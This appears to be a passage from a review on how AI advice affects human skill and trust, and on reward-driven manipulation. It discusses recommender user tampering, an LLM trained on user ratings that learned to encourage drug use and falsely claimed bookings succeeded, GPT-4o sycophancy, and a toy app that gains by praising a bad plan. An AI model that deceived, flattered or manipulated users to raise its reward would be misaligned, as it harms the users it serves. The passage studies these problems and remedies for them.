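and θ cancels. B doesn't depend on θ either, because accuracy and expected engagement are both linear in it. The best policy is a fixed rule for each kind of situation, which at the standard settings is to advise only in unfamiliar ones. The published simulations fit this, since the AI advised either about half the time or always. Tracking engagement would matter in a model with a threshold, for example if people uninstalled the app once their engagement fell below 0.2.

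Because of the fourth step, the AI raises a person's engagement slightly more by staying silent and letting them fail than by helping them. At these settings, the loss from the failed decision outweighs the value of the extra engagement, so the AI still helps.

Steyvers and Mayer have no data from people, so their percentages illustrate their assumptions. They assume that the advice is never wrong, which rules out a well-documented cause of distrust. People lose confidence in an algorithm after they see it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are.

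In a large experiment, Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a system that aims to give advice only when it is likely to help. People using it did better than people alone or the algorithm alone. This gain isn't evidence that people stayed engaged for longer, because selective advice can help simply by leaving out messages that would have misled them.

### Precise advice and broad advice

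Skill can improve or decline with experience. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri model someone who first works with advice and later without it. The probability that they choose the best action with advice is f + ge, where f is how easy the advice is to follow, e is their effort and g is how much effort helps. Precise advice ("charge 60%") has a high f and a low g. Broad advice ("charge enough for this segment and the next") is harder to follow, but thinking it through helps more, so f is lower and g is higher.

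Effort costs ke²/2 and a right decision is worth r more than a wrong one, so the person chooses e = rg/k. Later, without advice, effort e₂ leads to the best action with probability

e₂ [ λ + (1 − δ)² f + (1 − δ) ge ].

Here λ is what effort achieves without any earlier learning, and δ measures how different the new task is, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). What someone copied, f, loses its value faster than what they worked out, ge. One set of values from the paper (r = 1, k = 2, λ = 0.7, with f = 0.5 and g = 0.1 for precise advice and f = 0.3 and g = 0.6 for broad advice) gives these chances of a right decision:

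| | With advice | Later, δ = 0 | Later, δ = 0.5 | Later, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 50.5% | 72.6% | 34.2% | 24.5% |
| Broad | 48.0% | 69.6% | 37.4% | 24.5% |

The levels are arbitrary, but the pattern is a prediction. Broad advice should help later only if the new task is somewhat different from the old one. If the tasks are the same, copying is good enough, and nothing learned on the old task applies to an unrelated one.

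### The electric-car game over seven rounds

Blaettchen and Sinchaisri tested this with their charging game in two studies, with 90 and 400 participants. Everyone played seven rounds: first two without advice, then two or three with it, then the rest without it again. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri pooled the 490 participants and found a striking reversal:

| | Precise advice | Broad advice |
|---|---|---|
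| "Compliance" while advice was available | 82% | 51% |
| "Compliance" later, on a familiar map | 52% | 68% |
| "Compliance" later, on a changed task | 47% | 61% |
| Median loss per round while advice was available | 18 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Median loss per round on the changed task | 142 minutes | 89 minutes |

"Compliance" again means matching the optimal action to within five minutes. Once the advice has stopped, this measures skill, so the reversal was in the baseline policy.

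If we take the losses at face value, precise advice saves 49 minutes in a round with advice and loses 53 in a later round without it. A company would prefer precise advice if the system was available for at least slightly more than half of the trips. This is a rough guide, because medians can't be added the way averages can.

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri report an "observed gap" of 223 minutes between the optimal policy and drivers with precise advice, but this figure can't be right. By their own decomposition, the gap is the average total loss per round. If half of the drivers lost at most 18 minutes, the other half would have to lose at least 428 on average for the mean to be 223, which is more than the 300-minute penalty for running out of charge. The gap for people before they had any advice is also 223 minutes, which would mean that precise advice achieved nothing. Yet the paper estimates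 that this advice removed 85–95% of the potential loss at each stop. It looks like the figure for unaided drivers was mistakenly repeated for drivers with precise advice.

The pooling also causes problems. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri describe rounds 3 to 5 as the advice phase, but the larger study gave advice only in rounds 3 and 4. They also treat round 6 as a familiar map, although half of the people in that study were by then on a longer map they had never seen.

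The original analysis treats the studies separately, and its results are more modest. It scores each round by the share of the possible improvement over the worst case that the driver achieved. In the first study, people who had received precise advice were still ahead when they replayed the same map without it. On the longer map, those who had received broad advice scored higher, 0.74 versus 0.67 in one traffic condition and 0.70 versus 0.62 in the other, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

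The second study varied how much the task changed. When the map stayed the same but the traffic ranges changed, people who had received broad advice scored 0.87 and those who had received precise advice scored 0.72, a statistically significant difference. On the new, longer map, everyone averaged 0.86. The model predicts this pattern, but the significant result comes from people who saw no explanations, about 33 for each type of advice.

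Adding a short reason to each recommendation mostly removed the difference in later scores between people given precise advice and people given broad advice. In the familiar sequence, it raised later scores after precise advice from 0.75 to 0.87, while scores after broad advice fell from 0.89 to 0.85. People with precise advice also did best while they had it, so a precise recommendation with a reason may be the best of the options tested. On the new map, the reasons didn't help people adapt.

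In the first study, among people who played almost optimally with advice, 76% of those given broad advice kept it up afterwards, compared with 55% of those given precise advice. This difference is weaker evidence for broad advice than it seems. Almost anyone can play well when told the exact number, so the people who played well on a vague hint were probably better players to begin with.

Blaettchen and Sinchaisri also tried to separate compliance from skill. Like Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, they treated behaviour with advice as a mixture of the advice and the driver's own policy. They estimated that policy with inverse reinforcement learning, which uses people's actions to infer the goals they seem to pursue, such as saving time, keeping a safety margin or keeping things simple. They let the weights on these goals change between phases. By this measure, which doesn't count mere agreement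 with the advice as compliance, drivers still complied clearly more with precise advice than with broad advice. Adding a reason to broad advice raised compliance to about the level for precise advice without a reason.

Neither study had a group that played all seven rounds without advice. The experiments can therefore show which types of advice people learned more from, but not whether any type taught them more than practice alone would have.

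### Choosing what people get to see

An AI can also affect learning through the information it shows. In *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, by Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), an AI chooses which diagnostic tests a doctor sees for each patient. The doctor predicts an outcome by weighting the test results, and learns the right weight for a test only by seeing that test. Earlier work shows that the AI should always show the same tests if their results are unrelated. Guan and colleagues prove that always showing the same tests can be arbitrarily bad when the results are correlated.

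Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.5, the outcome is x₁ + x₂, and an AI chooses which one result the doctor sees for each patient. The doctor starts by giving both tests a weight of 0. If the AI always shows test 1, the doctor eventually gives it the correct weight of 1. The doctor can estimate the missing x₂, which is on average half of x₁, but still gives it a weight of 0 and so predicts x₁, with an average squared error of 1. If the AI alternates between the tests, the doctor learns both weights and predicts 1.5x₁ when shown test 1. The average squared error falls to 0.75, the lowest possible with one test.

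Alternating has a short-term cost, because the doctor learns each weight more slowly. Guan and colleagues work out when it is worth paying in the symmetric case. If each viewing divides the error in a weight by α, and the discount factor is δ, the AI should alternate when the correlation exceeds

√[ (1 − δ) / (1 − δ/α²) ].

When each viewing halves the error, this threshold is 0.36 for δ = 0.9 and 0.12 for δ = 0.99, so an AI that weights the distant future heavily should vary the tests even if they are only weakly related. In this example the two tests are equally useful, so the AI can alternate between them forever. Normally one set of tests is better than the rest, and the best policy is to vary the tests for a while, then settle on a fixed set. Finding the best policy exactly is NP-hard, but the paper gives a method that works for short horizons and a good approximation for long ones.

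The AI here does not need to infer a hidden state, because what a doctor knows depends only on how many times they have seen each test. The learning rule behind this is doubtful, however. A doctor who saw only test 1 and the outcomes could notice that the outcome tends to be 1.5 times the test result, use that figure directly, and do just as well as a doctor who had seen both tests. Guan and colleagues leave out this kind of learning, and they test their method only on synthetic data. Their result is a reason to worry about doctors who reason through the missing tests with bad weights, but we don't know how common such doctors are.

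### Training an AI to help people learn

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put learning into the reward and tested the resulting policies on people. Participants chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person better. For each question, the AI could give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help only on request, or nothing. The reward was

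r = (1 − λ)p + λd,

where p is 1 if the person answered this question correctly, and d is 1 if they answered a later, unaided question about the same concept correctly. With λ = 0 the AI cares only about accuracy now, and with λ = 1 only about learning.

The state had 64 possible values, each combining the concept in question, the person's starting knowledge, their record on that concept so far, whether the AI was right, and the person's "need for cognition", a questionnaire score for how much someone likes to think hard. The record on the concept is a flawed stand-in for hidden skill because it counts answers that people got right with the AI's help.

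The researchers first gave 142 people help chosen more or less at random, then used Q-learning on those records to find a policy for each objective. They compared the policies in two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants.

In both experiments, people using the accuracy policies answered more questions correctly than people who always got a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, those with a high need for cognition answered 75% of questions correctly, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. In the second, those with a low need for cognition answered 77% correctly, compared with 73% for the AI.

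However, the policies were given information about when the AI was wrong, and they often withheld help in those cases. Buçinca and colleagues say this is unrealistic. With only two options, an AI with this information could switch to the other option whenever its recommendation was wrong and be right every time, so the comparison with the AI alone isn't fair. The experiments show that withholding wrong advice helps people, but how much a real system could gain depends on how well it can predict its mistakes.

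Learning was much harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy, but no more than with constant recommendations and explanations. In the second, learning did not differ significantly between any of the six policies. The learning policy also usually made people less accurate while they were using it.

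Buçinca and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak result. The second experiment had 15 practice questions instead of 21, to make room for a longer test, and the explanations listed facts, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals", when the hard part of the task was weighing one need against another. If people learn little from any of the four kinds of help, they can't learn much from a policy that chooses among them.

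A policy with λ = 0.5 did about as well on accuracy as the accuracy policy and about as well on learning as the learning policy. But all the policies taught about equally well, so this result is little evidence that the policy removes the trade-off.

The experiments also weaken the assumption that people who follow bad advice aren't thinking. In the second experiment, participants with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they were also misled more often when the AI was wrong. The difference in learning is less certain than the accuracy results, because the test across all six policies found no difference in learning. But in the first experiment, too, how often people were misled was unrelated to how much they learned (the correlation was 0.008), so a designer can't use one as a measure of the other.

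When help was available on request, people with a high need for cognition opened it 52% of the time, while those with a low need opened it only 21% of the time. For the second group, offering help on request was close to offering none, and the learned policies used it that way.

### When the AI learns from assisted decisions

The AI may change along with the people. Many companies train each new model on decisions their own staff made while using the previous one. *Towards Equilibrium in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) studies where this loop ends up. If people improve on the model's suggestions, each new model learns from better examples until people can add nothing more. If people make the suggestions worse, quality falls with each round.

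The researchers analysed results from 1,289 people who chose items to pack under a weight limit, with suggestions from models of different quality. When the model's solutions were worth 72% of the best possible value, people reached 89%. When they were worth 92%, people reached only 92.6%, so quality should settle at about 92%.

People without suggestions already scored 89–90%, so the loop would raise their scores by only two or three points. The researchers trained the models separately instead of running the loop, and assumed that each new model would copy people's decisions perfectly. Each participant also saw only one model, so the forecast leaves out any change in trust or skill as the models improve.

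### Measuring skill outside the laboratory

A company that tracks how much its staff gain from AI, but not their actual scores, can easily miss a loss of skill. Heydari (2026) gives the arithmetic in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*. Suppose people score 90 with the AI and 80 without it, and a few years later they score 85 and 70. The benefit of the AI has grown from 10 points to 15, although people score lower both with and without it. Comparing the combined score with the better of the person alone and the AI alone can also hide the decline. If the AI alone scores 75 throughout, that difference is 10 points in both years.

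Heydari's framework compares ways of organising the work by adding the difference in their immediate results to the discounted difference in the value of the situations they lead to, then subtracting any loss from switching. This is ordinary dynamic programming, but it separates three claims that people often run together: that using the AI changes people's skills, that this change alters which arrangement works best, and that measuring skills and responding to them is worthwhile. Evidence that skills change isn't evidence for the other two claims.

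The clearest field evidence for the first claim comes from an experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and others (2025), which Heydari cites. Students with a standard GPT-4 interface did better than a control group while they had it, and worse after it was removed. A tutoring version with guidance from teachers largely avoided the later loss. Because the control group practised without AI, the experiment shows that one form of help left people with less skill than they would otherwise have had, which the charging game couldn't show. The tutoring version used the same model, so the difference must come from how it gave help.

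The evidence on professionals is thinner. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri cite a 2014 study of airline automation that linked heavy use of autopilot to weaker manual flying. Heydari discusses the MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening, where an AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them spot cancers. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. The AI arrangement reduced reading work by 44.3% with a similar rate of detection. In follow-up results published in 2026, it caught a larger share of cancers without more false alarms. The trial is strong evidence about the two arrangements, but it wasn't designed to measure whether radiologists who work this way for years become better or worse at reading scans themselves.

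A hospital could look for deskilling by comparing how often its doctors find disease unaided before and after it introduces an AI. If the rate fell from 30% to 25%, the doctors might have lost skill, but the patients might also have changed, or doctors might be sending the difficult cases to the AI and keeping the easy ones. A comparison with similar doctors who never had the AI would rule out some of these other explanations, and random assignment would rule out more.

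Taking the AI away for a day shows what doctors can do without it now. As Heydari points out, it can't show what they would have learned in the same years without it, and measuring that requires some doctors to work without the AI from the start. Wang and Baiocchi's trial design covers both questions, because some people never get advice and others lose it at random times. But a hospital running such a trial would have to withhold from some doctors, for years, a tool that it may already believe finds more cancers.

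## The incentive to change the person

In the sections above, changes in people's trust and skill were side effects of advice. An AI that learns from reward over several decisions may also have an incentive to cause them. In standard reinforcement learning, the learner is usually meant to change its environment to earn more reward, as when a robot clears a path before driving down it. But if the learner earns more reward by changing a person's beliefs or preferences, it may be manipulating that person.

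### One person, two decisions, three rewards

Suppose an app advises someone on two decisions. The person's own plan is worth nothing in either decision, while a better plan is worth 10 in the first and 20 in the second. For each decision, the app can recommend the better plan or praise the person's own. The person normally has a 50% chance of accepting a recommendation to switch. But if the app praised their first plan, they trust the app more and have a 90% chance of accepting a recommendation to switch in the second decision. They give a thumbs-up 90% of the time when the app praises their plan and 40% of the time when it recommends switching.

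The table gives the expected totals for three strategies. The last column shows how often the person does what the app recommends, with praise counted as a recommendation to keep the current plan.

| Strategy | Value of decisions | Thumbs-up | Recommendations matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the better plan twice | 15 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Praise first, then recommend | 18 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Praise twice | 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

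If the reward is the value of the decisions, the app should praise a bad plan first. This loses 5 on the first decision and gains 8 on the second. The person ends up better off on average, but only because the app misled them, and the trick would probably fail if they knew why it had praised them. If both decisions were worth 10, the gain on the second would be only 4, so the app should recommend the better plan both times.

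Rewarding real outcomes therefore discourages bad advice but still allows deception that increases later rewards. It also protects the person only if they care about those outcomes. An app rewarded for a shop's sales can increase its reward by making customers want things they don't need. The exaggerated hotel price recommendations were a milder case, because the software company and the hotels both wanted the hotels to earn more.

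If the reward is approval, the app maximizes it by praising both plans, even though the person gains nothing. It can learn to do this without planning ahead, because praise immediately earns more thumbs-up.

A reward for matched recommendations also favours praising twice, because the easiest advice for people to follow is to do what they already planned. If the company could measure true compliance and reward only the switches that the app caused, praise would earn nothing by itself, but the app would earn as much for talking someone out of a good plan as out of a bad one. It would also gain from people losing the skill to judge its advice, which until now has been an unintended effect.

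### From recommender systems to chatbots

Researchers first studied this incentive in systems that recommend articles and videos. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, distinguish two ways for a recommendation to get clicks. The user may like the article, or the article may change the user's opinions so that they click more on later ones. The designer wants only the first, but a learner that maximises total clicks counts clicks from both equally. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits *user tampering* if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations couldn't change people.

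In one experiment, a Q-learning program learned to recommend 30 political articles in a row to simulated users. A strongly left-wing user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more partisan. The program learned to use roughly the first quarter of the session to find out which side a user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the other side until halfway through, though few users clicked on them. In the second half, it showed the now more partisan users articles from their own side.

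The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result is evidence about the learner, not about real readers. Tampering wasn't necessary for a good score, since a simple recommender that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful one earned similar rewards.

In these simulations the reward was always a click, even though the user's opinions changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the person's idea of a good outcome change too. It adds the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the Markov decision process. The reward for the same event then depends on that state, which the AI's actions can alter.

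In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob. Bob hates the first one, for a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him gives a higher total than not converting him from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for people with two possible cognitive states and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

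Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it encouraged users to take drugs if they wanted that encouragement. It also told users that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed. These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so this behaviour didn't require a long-term plan.

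In another test, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling.

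Other programs simulated the users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments can't show how common such users are. But something similar, though milder, happened with real users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes weakened the main reward signal. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

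### What sycophancy does to people

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic model and half to a non-sycophantic one. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were 0.5 points less willing to make amends. Yet they rated the AI's answers 9% higher, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its model on these ratings would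 therefore teach it to leave conflicts unresolved.

The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026 has three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, neither a neutral tone nor telling people that the response came from an AI removed the effect.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with invented conflicts, the comparison group read a response that agreed with the forum's verdict against the writer, so the difference between the groups reflects criticism as well as praise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presents several points of view. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the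 other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the criticism that the comparison group read.

Ibrahim and colleagues did find differences over a longer period. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI discussed a personal matter with it every other day. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it and had stronger intentions to act on its advice. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. This difference in satisfaction is small, and the measure was exploratory.

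In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly with all three kinds of AI without knowing which was which. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### How often people follow personal advice

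People don't always act on advice they intend to follow. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to spend 20 minutes discussing either a personal issue (health, careers or relationships) or their hobbies with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. Even when another AI judged the advice to be high-stakes, over 60% reported following it.

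These figures measure agreement with the advice as well as compliance, because there was no comparison group of people who had the same problems but received no advice. People also reported their own behaviour, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. However, people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that the advice had some influence.

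Following the advice didn't bring any clear benefit. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the groups didn't differ at the follow-up. Those who had followed advice felt better than those who hadn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. The chatbot had an extra filter that replaced potentially harmful responses, so the trial can't show how safe it is to follow ordinary chatbots.

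Half of the people who discussed a personal issue did so with a chatbot that had their personal details and survey answers. This raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The chatbot's overall sycophancy was unrelated to whether people followed its advice, but there was more flattery in conversations where people later did. The researchers didn't vary flattery experimentally, so it may not have been the cause.

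Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, got a different result for personalisation. They had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version had a memory of earlier conversations, one had answers from a survey, and one had no personal information. After the first day, people with either personalised version reported taking up less of the advice than people with the unpersonalised one. But the version with a memory had no earlier conversations to use yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off, rather than the personal information itself. Uptake then rose in all three groups.

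Over the five days, people also became less comfortable asking other people for advice, except in the group whose chatbot used the survey. Every group used an AI, so the study can't show whether the conversations caused this decline. The difference between the groups is better evidence because the researchers assigned people at random.

Findings on personalised persuasion are also mixed. Matz and others (2024), cited by Akbulut and colleagues, found that messages from ChatGPT were more persuasive when they matched a person's personality or politics. However, Hackenburg and others (2025) found that in political conversations, tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference compared with the model's size, training and rhetorical strategy. These findings can both be true, since tailoring may help a little while other methods help more. An AI therefore doesn't need to know much about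 a particular person to influence them.

### Does modelling the person restrain the AI or help it?

Leaving the person out of the model doesn't remove the incentive to change them. The program that polarised simulated readers had no model of their opinions. It only counted what it had recommended and what they had clicked on, which was enough to learn what worked. A composite model has the same weakness, because it records that a recommendation leads to more reward later but not whether the person changed.

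A separated model makes the change visible. In the two-decision example, it would show compliance rising from 50% to 90% after praise, and a designer could see that the higher total depends entirely on this rise. The designer could then forbid the strategy or keep the app from gaining anything from it.

Anyone who wants more compliance can use the same estimate to work out how to get it. *Leveraging Interpretable Human Models to Personalize AI interventions for Behavior Change* (Nofshin, 2024) describes an AI that tries to get people to stick to tasks such as physical therapy, and that may have only tens or hundreds of interactions with each person. The AI uses a simple model in which people move step by step towards a goal, slip back or give up. In simulations, it learned how to influence each person faster than versions without the model. The purpose was to help people reach their own goals,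 but a company could use the same method to sell them things.

Explicitly modelling the person therefore restrains the AI only if the designer also changes what the AI optimises. Most proposed remedies change the objective, and many of them need a model of the person.

### Remedies and their problems

The simplest remedy is to hold the response model fixed while the AI plans. If the app assumes that compliance will stay at 50% whatever it does, praising first is worth only 10, while recommending the better plan twice is worth 15, so the incentive disappears. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that people also change for their own reasons. A reader who becomes interested in politics would keep getting few political articles, because the recommender relies on an outdated model. If the designer updates the model, the new version will include changes that the recommender caused as well as those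 it didn't.

Fixing the model also doesn't stop the app from giving praise that is rewarded immediately. If the reward is thumbs-up, the app will still praise both plans, because people already like praise.

*Path-specific objectives*, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed in 2022, count only reward that arises in permitted ways. The app may earn reward because the person takes a better action, but not because its earlier advice changed how they respond. The app therefore evaluates later decisions as if the person had developed without its influence. If compliance would have risen to 60% without the app's influence, the app plans for 60% at the second decision, whatever it did at the first.

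This allows for natural change, but someone has to estimate what people would have been like without the AI, which is difficult once everyone uses it. Someone also has to decide which paths to permit. A good explanation works by changing what a person believes, so a rule against earning reward by changing beliefs would remove the incentive to teach.

Removing the reward for influencing people doesn't stop an AI from influencing them as a side effect, either. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. If the AI serves the preferences that Derek would have had without it, it encourages him to become a poet. His preferences then change, and he is miserable.

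Judging the AI by a person's original preferences fails in the same way, since Derek's original wish was to be a poet. It can also lock people into views they would otherwise have outgrown. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him believing and convert him back if he starts to doubt.

Asking people afterwards whether they are satisfied is no safer, because the AI then gains by changing them into people who are satisfied. For example, once the AI has converted Bob into a believer, he is glad that it did.

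Another option is to use a person's considered preferences, meaning what they would want if they were better informed and free of bias. If the designer knew these, the AI could safely ignore a craving for praise. But someone has to decide which preferences count as considered, and there is no agreed test. A company could easily conclude that its customers would want its product if they reflected on it.

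A shorter planning horizon removes some incentives and creates others. An AI that looked only one step ahead wouldn't convert Bob, because showing him the first conspiracy theory reduces its reward by 100. But it might show clickbait, which gets a click now and makes people trust later recommendations less. An AI with a longer horizon would take that loss of trust into account.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious problem with each. Their own most cautious proposal allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would like it at least as much as no AI influence. This rules out converting Bob, since the original Bob objects. It also rules out anything that even one version would dislike, which in some cases leaves the AI with nothing to do.

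### Influence that people ask for

A ban on influence would also rule out services that people want. Suppose the story of Bob were about exercise instead of conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first session, comes to love running and is glad that the app pushed him. The numbers are the same, but most people would see this as help. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their example, and conclude that the mathematics alone may not be enough to distinguish good influence from bad.

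One difference is whether the person asked for the change. Nofshin's AI helps people pursue goals they have set for themselves, such as being more active, when the immediate effort puts them off. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of an app whose chatbot coaches US college students and suggests activities to improve their well-being. Someone who signs up for a coach like this expects it to try to change their habits.

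However, people can agree to the goal without agreeing to every method. Nofshin's AI would earn reward when the person performs the desired behaviour, such as walking more. This is close to rewarding compliance, and an app that maximised steps might frighten people about their health or push them to walk on an injured ankle. A designer can reduce this risk by telling users which methods the app uses, letting them switch it off, and checking later whether they are healthier, not just whether they complied.

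People may also change their minds about being influenced. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either override what she wants now or abandon the help she asked for earlier. A company could let Alice choose in advance how hard it should be to cancel her instruction, for example by requiring a day's wait, but she might object to that too when she is hungry.
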